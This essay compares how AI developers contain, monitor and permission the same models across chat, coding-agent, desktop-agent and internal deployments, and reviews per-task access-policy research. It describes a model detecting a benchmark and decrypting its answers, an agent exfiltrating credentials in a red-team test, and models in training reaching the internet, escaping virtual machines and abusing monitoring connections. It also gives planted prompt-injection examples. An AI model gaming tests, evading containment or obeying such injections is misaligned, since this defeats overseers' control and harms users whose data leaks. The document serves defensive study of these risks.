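# Whether containment, monitoring and intervention should depend on how an AI system is deployed

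## What is being decided, and what makes one deployment differ from another?

An AI model is a program trained on large amounts of data to produce text, computer code and, when connected to other software, actions. Developers usually put the same model into many products. They limit what it can open or change, check what it does, and set up ways to stop it. Developers, their customers and regulators have to decide how much these safeguards should differ from one product to the next.

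The same model might be deployed in three ways. In a public chat service, it sometimes writes a small program to answer a question, and the program runs in a temporary workspace on the provider's servers. On a programmer's laptop, it works as a coding agent that can edit files and run commands. An agent is a system that plans and carries out several steps towards a goal with little human involvement. Inside a company, the model holds production credentials, which give it access to the live systems the business depends on. All three kinds of deployment already exist. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* covers a chat service and a laptop agent like these, and it opens with internal agents whose access would let them take down one of Anthropic's own services.

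The model has the same abilities and faults in all three cases. The biggest difference is the blast radius, the most damage a system could do with the access it has. In the first case it could damage a throwaway workspace, in the second a programmer's files, and in the third a running business. The question is which protections should be the same in all three.

### Containment, monitoring and intervention

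Containment uses controls outside a model to limit what the model can read, change or contact. The usual example is a sandbox, an environment where a program can reach only what the operator allows. If the sandbox has no internet connection, a program inside it cannot send a stolen file anywhere, even if the model instructs it to.

Monitoring means checking a system's inputs, outputs, reasoning or actions for signs of harm. A chat provider might run a second, smaller model that scores each draft answer for dangerous content. Intervention means responding to signs of harm, for example by blocking the answer, pausing the system, withdrawing its access or shutting it down. *The Singapore Consensus* (Tegmark, Mindermann and colleagues, 2025), a statement of research priorities from a conference of AI scientists, groups monitoring and intervention as "control", in the engineering sense of a loop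 that observes a system and corrects it. A safeguard is any containment, monitoring or intervention measure.

Containment, monitoring and intervention depend on different things. A sandbox works even if nobody recognises the harm, but it makes the system less useful, and Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the *International AI Safety Report*, point out that sandboxing is not always workable where a system has to act directly in the world. A monitor leaves the system free to act, but fails when it does not recognise harmful behaviour. Intervention needs time before the harm is done. Manheim and Homewood (2025), in *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, distinguish control, which acts before or during operation to prevent a failure, from oversight, which reviews past behaviour or sets policy. On this account, reading yesterday's logs is oversight. It may prevent the next accident, but it does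 not restore a database that the agent deleted yesterday.

### The features of a deployment context

A system's deployment context is all the circumstances in which it runs, including its users, what it can reach, what harm it could do, who supervises it and who operates the machines. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025) defines it more narrowly as the intended use plus the environment, and gives an example of why neither alone is a good guide to the stakes. A system that transliterates old documents in a military archive and a system that works in active targeting both belong to "the military", but only the second is high-stakes.

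The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), guidance from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) for organisations that deploy agents, sorts the features of a use case into those that make an error worse and those that make it more likely. Some features also matter because they determine whether anyone could catch the error in time.

Severity depends first on the tools and data an agent can reach. An agent that can only read a database cannot corrupt it, while one that can operate a web browser can do roughly what a person at the same desk could. A read-only agent with access to customer records can still leak them if it can also contact outside services. Severity also depends on whether someone can reverse the action. An agent that books a meeting on the wrong day can rebook it, as IMDA observes, but an e-mail sent to an outside party cannot be taken back.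 Software practitioners seem to reason this way too. In the interviews and survey for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), they cared whether they could undo an agent's action and work out afterwards what had happened, as well as whether the rules allowed the action.

The likelihood of harm depends partly on the user's intent. The operator of a public chat service has to expect that some users want to do harm, while a company can at least choose which employees get an agent. The likelihood also depends on how much hostile content the system is exposed to. An agent that browses the open web reads pages that anyone can write, and some contain prompt injections, which are instructions an attacker plants hoping the model will follow them as if they came from its user. An agent that reads only an internal handbook maintained by trusted staff encounters far fewer injections.

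Whether anyone catches the error depends on several things that have little to do with the model. One is the user's skill, since a programmer can usually judge whether a command is safe to run and an office worker often cannot. Another is speed. Manheim and Homewood give the example of fuel-injector pumps, which work too quickly for humans to supervise, so engineers have to define safe limits in advance and build them in. The number of copies also matters. If a harmful action slips past a safeguard once in a million actions, one agent that takes a thousand actions a day would produce such a slip about every three years, and ten thousand copies would together produce ten a day.

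Deployments also differ in who operates the machines. A developer that hosts its own model can monitor traffic, repair a filter and close an account. It loses most of this control with an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download and run. Bengio and colleagues note that nobody can recall the copies and that the developer cannot guarantee users will adopt a fix. The laptop agent often falls in between, because the model runs on the developer's servers while its commands run on the user's machine.

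Stix and colleagues define a high-stakes context as one where a malfunction would have severe effects, and where complexity and a short time to respond make the malfunction likely to spread. They say explicitly that a model need not malfunction more often in such a context. They list critical infrastructure, military use, and AI research and development. The last of these brings in internal deployment, which is the use of a model by the staff of the company that built it.

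A case in IMDA's framework shows that a deployment context can be smaller than a product, because an organisation can apply such features to each type of task. Dayos, a business-software company, built an agent to handle its internal IT requests and scored each type of request on how bad an error would be, whether someone could undo it, and whether a person could realistically review each step. The agent handles about 60% of requests alone, such as password resets, with an audit every two weeks. For another 30%, the agent diagnoses the fault and an engineer approves the repair. The agent does not handle the last 10%, which include security changes and releases to live systems. The account gives no error rates, so it cannot show whether Dayos drew the tiers in the right places.

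### Requirement, mechanism and setting

Asking whether safeguards should be the same everywhere is ambiguous because the question could refer to a requirement (the result somebody demands), a mechanism (the tool that secures it) or a setting (one of the tool's adjustable values). Each can be uniform or tailored, meaning chosen or adjusted for one deployment context, and the choice at one level does not determine the choice at the others. For example, a setting can vary while the mechanism stays the same. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading AI developers, describes how developers can use a language model to classify harmful content and adjust its threshold to suit their risk tolerance and the deployment context.

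The opposite case, one requirement and several mechanisms, is easier to overlook. Consider the rule that a person approves irreversible actions. IMDA recommends something close to it, with the permanent deletion of data, outgoing messages and payments as examples. The rule makes sense in all three of the deployments above, but it could hardly take the same form in each:

| Deployment | A typical irreversible action | A mechanism that could meet the rule | Settings to choose |
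|---|---|---|---|
| Chat service | Sending an e-mail from a linked account | The user confirms the finished message | Which linked services need confirmation |
| Agent on a laptop | Deleting files that have no backup | The programmer reads the command and approves it | Which folders and commands need no approval |
| Agent with production credentials | Deleting a customer database | The access system withholds the credential until a second engineer signs | How many people sign, and how long the credential lasts |

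If the company used the chat service's confirmation button for its production agent, it would comply with the wording of the rule but lose most of the benefit. The person who clicks it may not know enough to judge the action, or may lack the authority to permit it. Manheim and Homewood warn about such arrangements, in which a human approves a decision the system has in effect already made. IMDA suggests matching the form of approval to the case: a plain yes or no for access to a database, the chance to edit a complex plan, and a written justification for a high-risk action. It also prefers approvals that the surrounding system enforces to those that exist only as an instruction in the model's prompt, which the model may not follow.

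Another way to meet the rule is to have fewer irreversible actions. *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (2026), a paper on agents in regulated work, lists tool provisioning, tool fencing and write staging among the ways to adjust an agent's reach and how reversible its actions are. If the agent's changes wait in a holding area before they take effect, a deletion is only a proposal until then. So a deployment context is partly designed, and an organisation can sometimes change the deployment to suit the safeguards it already has.

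### Three designs

Under a uniform design, every deployment gets the same mechanisms with the same settings, so there is only one arrangement to test, repair and explain. Some safeguards suit this well. For example, Tegmark and colleagues describe a class of "conventional" monitoring methods that fit many types of AI system regardless of scope or domain. But shared limits are hard to set, because limits strict enough for the production agent would make the laptop agent nearly useless, while looser ones that suit the laptop would leave the production systems exposed.

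A fully tailored design is made from scratch for each deployment. The best argument for it is that, according to Manheim and Homewood, control needs either limits defined in advance or a person's judgment in real time, and limits defined for one context can fail when the context changes. But someone has to tailor the design well every time, and the team that knows the deployment best is often the team that wants its agent to do more.

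The third design gives each class of deployments a baseline set of safeguards, then allows tailoring. Security standards have long worked this way. The drug company MSD, another of IMDA's cases, does something similar with agents that come inside purchased software. By default, these agents stay within the vendor's own system, and MSD approves particular uses. Whether this design is much of a compromise depends on what goes into the baseline and whether tailoring may remove safeguards or only add them. IMDA's wording, that technical teams "implement or adapt" baseline guardrails, does not rule out removing them.

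### Light, medium and heavy containment

The idea of graded containment is older than any of these products. *Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Containment* (Babcock, Kramar and Yampolskiy, 2017) addresses laboratories that might one day build an artificial general intelligence, a system about as capable as a person at most mental work. Earlier writers had mostly assumed that the contained system would be superintelligent and had designed for the worst case. Babcock and colleagues called this heavy containment, which needs strong theoretical grounds for believing that the system cannot get around it. Their examples include restricting output to a few yes-or-no answers in shuffled order and putting the data centre somewhere very hard to reach.

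They doubted that working researchers would accept such handicaps. Light containment therefore consists of simple, convenient measures such as firewalls, virtual machines and software sandboxes. Medium containment may add modest costs if they stay within the same order of magnitude. It includes specialised hardware and independent real-time supervision that staff test with drills. Choosing a level means trading security against usability, but the argument for usability is also about security. Researchers may be tempted to break something critical if a container hinders their work too much, and in a race between laboratories, a team that adopted heavy containment would fall behind.

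Of the three levels, a light system uses a subset of a medium system's layers, and a medium system uses a subset of a heavy system's. This scheme resembles the later baseline with tailoring, in the version where tailoring only adds to the baseline.

It fits the present less well because Babcock and colleagues tied the level mainly to how capable the contained system might be, and they imagined a small, carefully screened staff around it. The three deployments above have the same capability but differ in access, users and exposure to outsiders. Babcock and colleagues also left for future work an analysis of the risk at each level to help developers determine which level they needed.

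### How little is known about safeguards in use

Much of that work remains undone. Bengio and colleagues, who drew on evidence published before December 2025, list "limited evidence on how effective safeguards are" across the diverse real-world uses of general-purpose AI as a key challenge for policymakers. Developers differ widely in how much they disclose about their safeguards and monitoring. Most of the available evidence comes from tests. For instance, developers' own figures for models released between May 2024 and August 2025 show prompt injections succeeding less often over time, though still at a relatively high rate when the attacker has ten attempts. Such figures are useful for comparing models, but they are of little use for judging a particular hospital's agent, with its own tools and staff. Bengio and colleagues add that the existence of an effective safeguard does not ensure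 safety, because adoption and implementation vary across developers and deployment contexts. The Frontier Model Forum, speaking for the developers, also says its work on best practice across different deployment contexts is unfinished.

The shortage of evidence is a problem for all three designs, though probably not equally. A uniform design needs proof that one arrangement works in many settings, while a fully tailored design needs separate proof for every arrangement. An organisation that runs one agent may never see enough failures to learn much from its own record. A shared baseline would let organisations pool their experience, but only if they report it, and policymakers currently have limited access to information about how developers and deployers test and monitor their systems.

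## How do developers contain the same model in different products and stages?

Anthropic uses the same Claude models in three products that can run code, and contains each one differently. claude.ai is the public chat service, Claude Code is a coding agent for programmers, and Claude Cowork is a desktop agent for general office work. Anthropic's May 2026 account of their containment covers the parts that failed or needed changing as well as those that worked.

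### Three products, three kinds of isolation

On claude.ai, the code runs in a container, a walled-off workspace on Anthropic's servers that exists for one session. Anthropic builds it with gVisor, open-source software that intercepts a program's requests to the operating system. None of the code runs on the user's computer, so Claude cannot damage anything there. Anthropic worried more about a program attacking its servers or reaching another customer's session. Most of its work before launch was traditional security engineering, such as configuring networks and making internal services authenticate to each other. The drawback is that claude.ai can do rather little, because it has no lasting workspace and cannot open files on the user's disk.

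A coding agent with those limits would be of little use. Claude Code therefore runs on the programmer's own machine, with access to its files, command line and network. At launch, Claude could read files freely but had to ask before it changed a file, ran a command or went online. Users tired of the requests within weeks, so Anthropic added a sandbox that the operating system enforces. Inside it, Claude can work on the project without asking, but network access is off by default.

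Many users of Cowork could not judge a shell command even with their full attention. Anthropic gave this product a virtual machine, which is a simulated computer with its own operating system and files. Code in the virtual machine can access only a settings folder and the folder the user chooses to share from the real computer. Two of the six main isolation mechanisms are outside the simulated operating system, so they would still work even if Claude gained full control inside it. Users can share the folder as read-only, with permission to write, or with permission to write but not delete. The last option prevents one kind of irreversible action, although a model could presumably still ruin a file by overwriting it.

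| | claude.ai | Claude Code | Claude Cowork |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can read | Files in the session's container | Files on the user's machine | The shared folder |
| Can write | The same container, which disappears after the session | The project's workspace | The shared folder, unless it is read-only |
| Can contact | Services the user links | Nothing by default | Approved destinations, plus services the user links |
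| The user's credentials | On the user's machine, out of reach | On the same machine as the agent | In the real machine's keychain; the virtual machine gets a limited token for the session |
| Cost of isolation | Starting a container | Very little delay, but the user has to understand commands | Starting a whole virtual machine |
| Blast radius, according to Anthropic | One container on its servers | The local workspace | The shared folder |

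The blast radius for Claude Code is about right for damage to files but too small for theft. In an exercise in February 2026, an Anthropic researcher tricked an employee into giving Claude Code a prompt that included a request to send out the employee's cloud credentials. Claude sent them in 24 of 25 attempts. Such credentials normally sit outside the project's workspace, and a limit on writing does not protect them. The model's own defences did not help either, because they are designed to catch departures from what the user wants, and here the request came from the user. Anthropic concluded that only limits on outgoing traffic and on readable files could have stopped the theft. So when a programmer opens the network for a project, the blast radius grows to include anything Claude can read.

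Outsiders reported three vulnerabilities that exposed another weakness of relying on user consent. In each case, some code ran before Claude Code had asked the user whether to trust the project. Anthropic now makes Claude Code wait for the user's answer before it processes a project's settings.

### Matching isolation to the user

Anthropic's rule, drawn from these products, is to "match isolation strength to the user's capacity for oversight". Where users cannot judge whether to allow an exception, the boundary has to be absolute and always on. Anthropic considers it a failure to put too much friction in experts' way, which makes the product worse, or to trust other users too much, which makes it dangerous.

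This explains the difference between Claude Code and Cowork well. It explains claude.ai less well. Users there do not oversee the code at all, and Anthropic isolates it strongly because many customers share the company's servers. Ownership of the machines seems to matter as much as oversight of the agent.

The rule also applies to a product's typical user, who may not be the actual user. An accountant who installs Claude Code gets the design meant for programmers. Being able to judge a command is also only part of oversight, because people who have that ability may still approve a command without reading it. The employee in the February exercise worked at an AI company and still ran the prompt. Expertise is not a substitute for limits on what an agent can read and send.

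### How isolation can hide the agent

The first version of Cowork ran the whole agent inside the virtual machine, including the agent loop, the program that passes the model's requests to its tools and returns the results. Anthropic saw a security advantage in this because nothing outside the virtual machine could exempt a command from containment. Claude Code has a privileged process outside its sandbox that decides whether to enforce the sandbox for each command, and a planted instruction or a careless click might cause it to make an exception.

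But if the virtual machine failed to start, Cowork did not work, and Claude could not help the user find out why. Anthropic moved the agent loop onto the user's computer and left only code execution inside the virtual machine. It says this had a minimal effect on security because the virtual machine still controls which files and networks that code can reach. This is plausible, though Anthropic gives no test results for the change.

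Anthropic also moved local connectors out of the virtual machine. These programs link Claude to tools on the same computer, such as a database. Inside the virtual machine they were hard to audit and tended to break when the machine was updated, and some could not work at all. Cowork now treats them like any other software a user installs, and administrators decide which to allow, so the product's safety depends more on the administrator than it did in the first design.

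Companies then found another problem, which is that the virtual machine containing Claude also blocks their own monitoring. Many of them run endpoint detection and response software, which watches the programs and files on employees' computers for signs of an attack. This software shows Cowork only as one opaque process. Anthropic lets administrators retrieve event logs afterwards, but admits that this doesn't replace live monitoring. In Manheim and Homewood's terms, the company loses some control and gets oversight instead.

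A lighter sandbox avoids some of this. OpenAI (2026) describes how its staff use Codex, its coding agent, in a sandbox on their machines. When Codex does something unusual, the endpoint software still raises an alert. Codex's logs then help explain what happened, since they include the user's request, the approvals, the tool results and any connections that the network rules blocked. An AI triage agent reads the logs and passes its analysis to the security team. OpenAI can therefore check the agent software's record against one from a separate product. A company using Cowork has to rely much more on Cowork's own logs.

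A stronger container may therefore not make a deployment safer overall. A company with a good security team might lose more from the missing alerts than it gains from the virtual machine, while a small firm that never had those alerts loses nothing. Anthropic's rule depends only on the user's ability to oversee the agent, but the organisation's ability matters too.

### OpenAI's layers and stages

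Anthropic compares finished products. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026) instead describes three stages for a model. The first is research, in which OpenAI trains and tests the model in sandboxed environments. The second is internal deployment, and the third is external deployment to other people and organisations.

OpenAI uses several layers of protection at every stage but relies on them to different degrees. Early on, it relies most on sandboxing and monitoring. Later, it relies increasingly on alignment (the model itself behaving as its developers intend) and on system-level controls in the software around the model. The main reason is that the company knows less about a new model. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* explains that a model in development may not have completed its safety and alignment training.

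When OpenAI deploys a model internally, employees can give it access to more of the internet, to Slack (a workplace messaging service), and to the company's code and infrastructure, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese report on the scheme. Most work that uses this access would be impossible in a sealed sandbox, so OpenAI relies more on alignment, system-level safeguards and live monitoring. It looks particularly for attempts to get round security limits or send sensitive data to unauthorised destinations.

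Developers still contain a model after it reaches customers. According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, Codex runs by default without network access, in a sandbox typically limited to the current workspace, and a separate policy sets when it must ask for approval. Claude Code has a similar arrangement. Codex users can loosen these limits, for example by allowing particular websites, and OpenAI presents the defaults as a baseline for reducing risk. The cloud version of Codex launched without network access.

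OpenAI's employees have less freedom to loosen Codex's restrictions than individual customers do. The company sets requirements that staff cannot override, including that Codex must stay in a sandbox that is either read-only or limited to writing in the workspace. Codex can fetch web pages only from OpenAI's cache, and unfamiliar network destinations need approval. Within these limits, OpenAI tries out different configurations for particular teams, groups of users or environments. Administrators at business customers can also set requirements that their users cannot override, but this is optional.

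Monitoring varies less from stage to stage than sandboxing does. OpenAI now monitors its most capable models across most internal and external settings, and in every internal deployment that uses tools. Its coverage was narrower before July 2026, when models it was testing broke into the AI platform Hugging Face. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) puts the overhead of monitoring at roughly 20% of the computing power used to run the monitored models, with large differences between workloads. This overhead gives developers a reason to monitor selectively.

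Safeguards can depend on a model's capabilities as well as its stage. In August, OpenAI began to require its strictest security for all work with Astra, a model that it thought might have critical hacking abilities, and for other cyber-related work. It required monitoring whenever Astra used tools, but for somewhat weaker models it required monitoring only during evaluations and reinforcement learning (in which a model learns from rewards). Two models in the same research cluster could therefore have different safeguards. OpenAI thus matched containment to capability, as Babcock and colleagues suggested, in addition to matching it to the setting.

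### The review between stages

OpenAI requires a safety review before a model can move to the next stage. The company evaluates the model and its safeguards together to judge whether the combined protections are sufficient for what the model can do and access. Its internal Safety Advisory Group may examine the decision, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board can oversee it. OpenAI has held back at least one model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because it needed more time to meet the company's standards.

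Some checks also apply within the research stage. *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) reports that every research job in which a model acts as an agent must have an approved safety case, a structured argument from evidence that the work is safe. OpenAI's safety cases may be less rigorous than the term suggests. According to its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, matching the rigour of safety cases in aviation or nuclear power is still an aspiration, because each new level of capability brings behaviour that is hard to anticipate.

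Reviewing the whole combination makes sense, since a weakness in one layer may matter only if another layer is also weak. However, employees get the model before customers do, even though an employee's agent with access to OpenAI's infrastructure could probably do more harm in one incident than a customer's agent confined to a laptop. External deployment is riskier in other ways, because there are many more copies and some users are hostile. Reviewers who treated internal use as a low-risk trial before launch would miss the risk from internal use, and the rule that all internal deployments with tools need monitoring seems to be partly a response to that risk.

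Anthropic recommends designing containment first and shaping the model's behaviour second, because anything probabilistic sometimes fails. On one test, for instance, prompt injections succeeded against Claude Opus 4.7 about 0.1% of the time on a single attempt, but 5–6% of the time when attackers had 100 attempts and could adapt. Anthropic's and OpenAI's practices overlap, although OpenAI's scheme can sound like the opposite advice. OpenAI keeps a sandbox around customers' agents, and Anthropic also relies on the model where a boundary would stop it doing useful work. The growing reliance on alignment is greatest where the model has the most freedom, so developers need good evidence that the model is aligned before they deploy it in those settings.

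### Training without the live internet

OpenAI's stages differ most clearly in internet access. Its most capable models now train without any live connection. A sandbox restricts each model's privileges, a virtual machine separates the model's work from the underlying computer, and network and cloud barriers cut the whole cluster off from the internet.

If customers will want a model to browse, it still has to learn to use websites. Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* describes an "offline world" of stored web pages that replaces the live internet. In it, models can use browsers, other computer tools and coding environments, but can communicate only with agents they are authorised to contact. OpenAI says training and most evaluation do not require the live internet. It plans to keep the rule until better safeguards justify wider access, but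 has not said what improvement would be enough.

On 20 September 2026, an OpenAI model in training got past the barriers and reached the live internet through a configuration mistake. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that the monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes and that a person began to review it three minutes later. OpenAI paused its frontier training and resumed it on 1 October. One incident cannot show how reliable the monitoring is, but it supports monitoring models even in an environment that is supposed to be sealed.

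During the pause, OpenAI had teams of its own models attack the barriers. According to a company statement in ETV Bharat's *After A String Of Rogue AI Incidents* (2026), they found no route to the internet that they could easily exploit while hiding from the monitors. This doesn't rule out routes that were harder to exploit or that the monitors would have caught. The agents did find previously unknown software flaws, ways out of virtual machines and hidden channels between agents that were meant to be separate. OpenAI contributed fixes to several open-source projects, and TechCentral.ie's *OpenAI disables live Internet access during training of advanced AI models* lists gVisor among them. gVisor is also the software around claude.ai's container, and Anthropic had described it as dependable in May. It may well be adequate for a chat service, but its good record there came before OpenAI's strongest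 models had used hundreds of billions of tokens (small units of text) to attack such barriers.

The tests also showed that monitoring can weaken containment, the reverse of the conflict in Cowork. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI had kept some outbound connections from its training environment for metrics, logging and authentication. In Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks*, the company reports that the attacking agents found vulnerabilities in almost all of these services and used them to get limited internet access. OpenAI has since patched the software and tightened the network limits. TechCentral.ie notes that the company does not think complete isolation is feasible yet, because some monitoring and testing still needs outside connections. Anyone who adds a monitor to a sealed environment therefore has to treat the monitor's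 connections as part of the containment.

Offline training also makes the later reviews more difficult. A stored copy of a website lacks the real site's changing content and other users, so good behaviour in the copy may not carry over to the real site. A model might also detect that it is being tested. Anthropic has seen Claude work out which benchmark it was taking and then decrypt the answers. Some evidence about how a model behaves with real access can therefore probably come only from internal deployment, where OpenAI has already begun to relax the containment. This is a reason to widen access gradually within that stage, but a weak reason to train online, where a model that OpenAI understands less well could harm people outside the company.

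### What eleven coding agents have in common

Anthropic and OpenAI are describing their own choices. *Harness Engineering* (Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues, 2026) compares more widely, using the source code of eleven coding agents, including Claude Code, Codex and Google's Gemini CLI. It covers the harness, which is all the software around the model that turns it into an agent. Safety was the feature that differed most among the eleven.

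Size did not explain the difference. Codex and Gemini CLI have sandboxes that work across the main operating systems, which takes thousands of lines of code. Hermes and OpenCode are also very large, but have no operating-system-level isolation. OpenCode parses each command to decide what needs permission, while Hermes concentrates on planted instructions and dangerous commands. Pi, a deliberately minimal agent, leaves isolation to extensions. Its developers argue in the documentation that a partial sandbox "would be easy to misunderstand as a security boundary".

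Barbaste and colleagues also say that users have to switch on Claude Code's sandbox themselves. If so, the limits Anthropic describes protect only users who turn it on. They based this on an unofficial copy of the code that was circulating in March 2026, so the default may have changed.

Their recommendations depend on the setting. For a developer's tool, where the user is fairly trustworthy, they suggest offering three modes. The first only reads and plans, the second asks for approval, and the third, which several products call "YOLO", approves everything. Detailed rules then determine which commands and files need permission. For enterprise, shared or automated use, they recommend a sandbox that the operating system enforces, rules in policy files, and a separate audit trail for each agent. This resembles Anthropic's rule in that enforced limits take over where a capable person may not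 be watching. The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, though, because they derived the advice partly from Claude Code.

Choosing a mode is harder for automated use, because there may be nobody to answer a request for approval. When OpenCode runs unattended, it rejects every such request. Gemini CLI's most permissive mode, which is intended for automated scripts, approves all actions. That can be reasonable inside a tight sandbox with nothing valuable in it, but on a machine with production credentials it would remove the human check without replacing it.

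For this reason, Barbaste and colleagues want minimum protections in any mode that otherwise approves everything. Their example is Hermes, which keeps blocking twelve kinds of command even in its YOLO mode, including commands that would erase a disk or shut down the machine. Hermes reads the setting for this mode only at startup, so that an instruction planted in a web page cannot switch it on later. Blocking destructive commands would prevent some disasters, but it would do little to stop an agent from quietly sending a file to the wrong place. Barbaste and colleagues did not test the eleven agents against each other, so their advice reflects what developers have built rather than measurements of which designs prevent more harm.

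Hermes also skips its checks for dangerous commands when the agent runs in a container with no access to the user's files, because those commands could destroy little there. It resumes the checks if the user connects a folder from the real machine.

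## Can access rules be written separately for each task?

Hermes changes its checks when a user connects a folder, so two sessions of the same product can have different safeguards. Some research systems go further and write new access rules for every task. The same agent would have different permissions when summarising email than when paying a bill.

### Least privilege

These systems apply least privilege, an old principle of computer security that a person or program should have only the access its job requires. Companies usually apply it roughly to their staff. Everyone in the accounts department gets whatever access accounts work might require, because nobody has time to change an employee's permissions several times a day.

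Noyan (2026), in *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents*, argues that agents don't need the compromise of a fixed role covering several tasks, because their tasks arrive as text that software can read. Fixed roles are also riskier for agents. Shi, He and colleagues (2025), in *Progent*, point out that an agent needs permission to send email if its task is to update Alice. If its task is to summarise unread messages, a prompt injection in one of them could use that permission to steal data. A fixed role that covers both tasks has to include permission to send.

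Access rules can be written for each task while safeguards stay largely uniform. The requirement (least privilege) and the mechanism (a program that checks each action) can be the same for every task, with only the settings changing.

### How Conseca writes and enforces a policy

*Contextual Agent Security* (Tsai and Bagdasarian, 2025) describes Conseca, a Google prototype for an agent that works with files and email on a Linux computer. A language model writes a policy for each user request before the agent starts work.

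The policy-writing model receives only information the developer trusts. In the prototype, this includes the request, the user's name, the date and time, email addresses and mail categories, and the names of files and folders. It doesn't include the contents of emails or files, since an attacker could have written them. The agent reads those contents only after the policy is fixed.

The model also gets documentation for the agent's tools and example policies to imitate. It then writes a policy that states, for each command, whether the agent may use it, what condition the command's arguments must meet, and the reason in plain English. In one example, Alice asks the agent to get her unread work email and respond to anything urgent. The policy permits sending email if the message comes from Alice, goes to a company address and has "urgent" in the subject line. It forbids deleting email because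 the task doesn't involve that.

A conventional program then compares each command with the policy. It doesn't use a language model, so planted instructions cannot cause it to make an exception. When it refuses a command, it gives the agent the reason, and the agent can try something else. This works only if the program is separate from the agent. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, 2026) examined four popular personal agents and found that all four enforced file access at the same privilege level as the code that processes incoming text.

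A user can approve the policy before the agent starts, or an auditor can read it in the logs later. The plain-English reasons make this easier, but somebody still has to check that they match the conditions. An auditor who read only the reasons in Alice's policy would think the recipient must be on the list of work users, but the condition accepts any address containing the company's domain.

Tsai and Bagdasarian tried the prototype on 20 tasks, such as backing up important files by email. The agent completed an average of 14.0 tasks with no policy, 12.2 under a fixed policy that banned only deletion, none under a fixed policy that banned all changes, and 12.0 with Conseca. They also planted an email containing an instruction to forward messages about security vulnerabilities. The unrestricted agent forwarded them even when the user had only asked it to categorise email. Conseca blocked the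 forwarding in every task except one in which the user had told the agent to follow instructions in urgent emails. Conseca therefore completed about as many tasks as the looser fixed policy and stopped an action which that policy allowed. The test used only one planted message and 20 invented tasks, so it shows that the idea can work but not how often it would.

### An example with invoices

Suppose an employee in accounts asks an agent to "summarise this week's invoices". A policy in Conseca's style might look like this:

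| Command | May the agent use it? | Condition | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| List or read files | Yes | Only in /invoices/2026-week-49 | The summary needs this week's invoices |
| Write, move or delete files | No | – | The summary goes back to the user in the chat |
| Send email | No | – | The user did not ask to send anything |
| Make a payment | No | – | The user did not ask to pay anything |

The agent asks to read an invoice in that folder from a supplier called Acme, and the checker permits it. The invoice contains an instruction for AI assistants to email the week's invoices to an outside address. If the agent follows this instruction and tries to send the email, the checker blocks it. The checker doesn't have to recognise the attack, because the rules for this task don't allow any email.

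The policy would not stop every attack. Acme's planted line could tell the agent to leave a rival's invoice out of the summary, and the agent could do that without breaking any rule. Shi and colleagues say explicitly that Progent, their own system, cannot prevent attacks on an agent's text output. The developer must also be careful about what to trust. Conseca's prototype trusts file names, but a supplier may have chosen the name of an invoice file, so here it would be safer to show the policy-writing model only folder names.

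### Progent and updating the rules

Conseca has a problem with tasks whose details the agent discovers along the way. If the user says "carry out the tasks requested in my manager's email", the policy-writing model has to guess what those tasks are because it cannot read the email.

Progent updates the policy during the task. In Shi and colleagues' example, a user asks an agent to carry out a to-do list that Alice has emailed. The first policy permits only a search for that email. The task on the list is to post a summary of recent messages to the user's Slack, so a language model proposes adding permission to read email and post to Slack. After the agent looks up the user's Slack name, the model narrows the Slack permission to posts addressed to that name.

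These updates depend on text that an attacker may have written, so Progent checks each one with a solver, a program that can prove whether a logical statement holds in every case. If the solver proves that the new policy permits only actions that the current one already permits, Progent applies the update automatically. Otherwise the update is an expansion, and Progent requests approval.

Shi and colleagues tested Progent on AgentDojo, a benchmark of banking, travel, Slack and office tasks with planted instructions. The attacks succeeded 39.9% of the time without a defence and 1.0% with Progent, and the agent completed about as many tasks as without it. With only the first policy and no updates, 2.5% of attacks succeeded. On another benchmark, Agent Security Bench, Progent reduced successful attacks from 70.3% to 3.9%. Most of the remaining failures there involved malicious tools whose names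 and descriptions resembled those of legitimate ones. These results are for a careless user who approves every expansion. When a careful person reviewed the first policy and every expansion on AgentDojo, no attacks succeeded. Only 6% of updates were expansions.

### Newer tests of the approach

Those figures come mostly from agents built on GPT-4o, and attacks succeed less often against newer models. In *Ajar*, Sharma, Lin and colleagues (2026) tried AgentDojo's standard attack on a current agent with no defence, and it failed. A low attack success rate is therefore weak evidence that a policy is good, so they instead checked which actions each defence would have permitted if the agent had requested them. For 97 harmless tasks, they generated thousands of necessary and unnecessary actions, and gave the unnecessary ones more weight if they were irreversible or affected other people or money.

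One study compared Progent with AC4A, a 2026 system that writes one policy per task, and with Claude Code's Auto mode, which has a model judge each action. All three used Claude Sonnet 5 to write the policies or make the judgments.

| Defence | Unnecessary access left open, weighted by harm | Necessary actions permitted | Tasks completed without the defence | Tasks completed with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
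| Progent | 10.3% | 90.2% | 87.6% | 87.6% |
| AC4A | 11.1% | 71.5% | 85.6% | 50.5% |
| Claude Code's Auto mode | 30.1%, on a smaller set of actions | Not measured | 92.4% | 89.0% |
| A list of the tools each task needs | 35.5% | 100% | Not measured | Not measured |

Progent left much less access open than a simple list of tools, without reducing the number of tasks completed. AC4A was about as strict overall but much worse at permitting necessary actions, so per-task rules can easily make an agent useless. Progent's rule updates are probably not the main reason for the difference. When Sharma and colleagues froze its first policy, it left 16.0% of the unnecessary access open but still permitted 88.8% of the necessary actions.

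Even Progent's rules were sometimes too loose on important details. In one task, the user asks the agent to adjust a rent payment according to the landlord's notice, which means changing it to 1,200. Progent's and AC4A's rules both specified the right tool and the right payment but not the amount, so they would have permitted a rent of 0.01 as well as 1,200. Sharma and colleagues' scores depend partly on their own judgment of what each task needs, because the benchmark could confirm only 27% of their labels.

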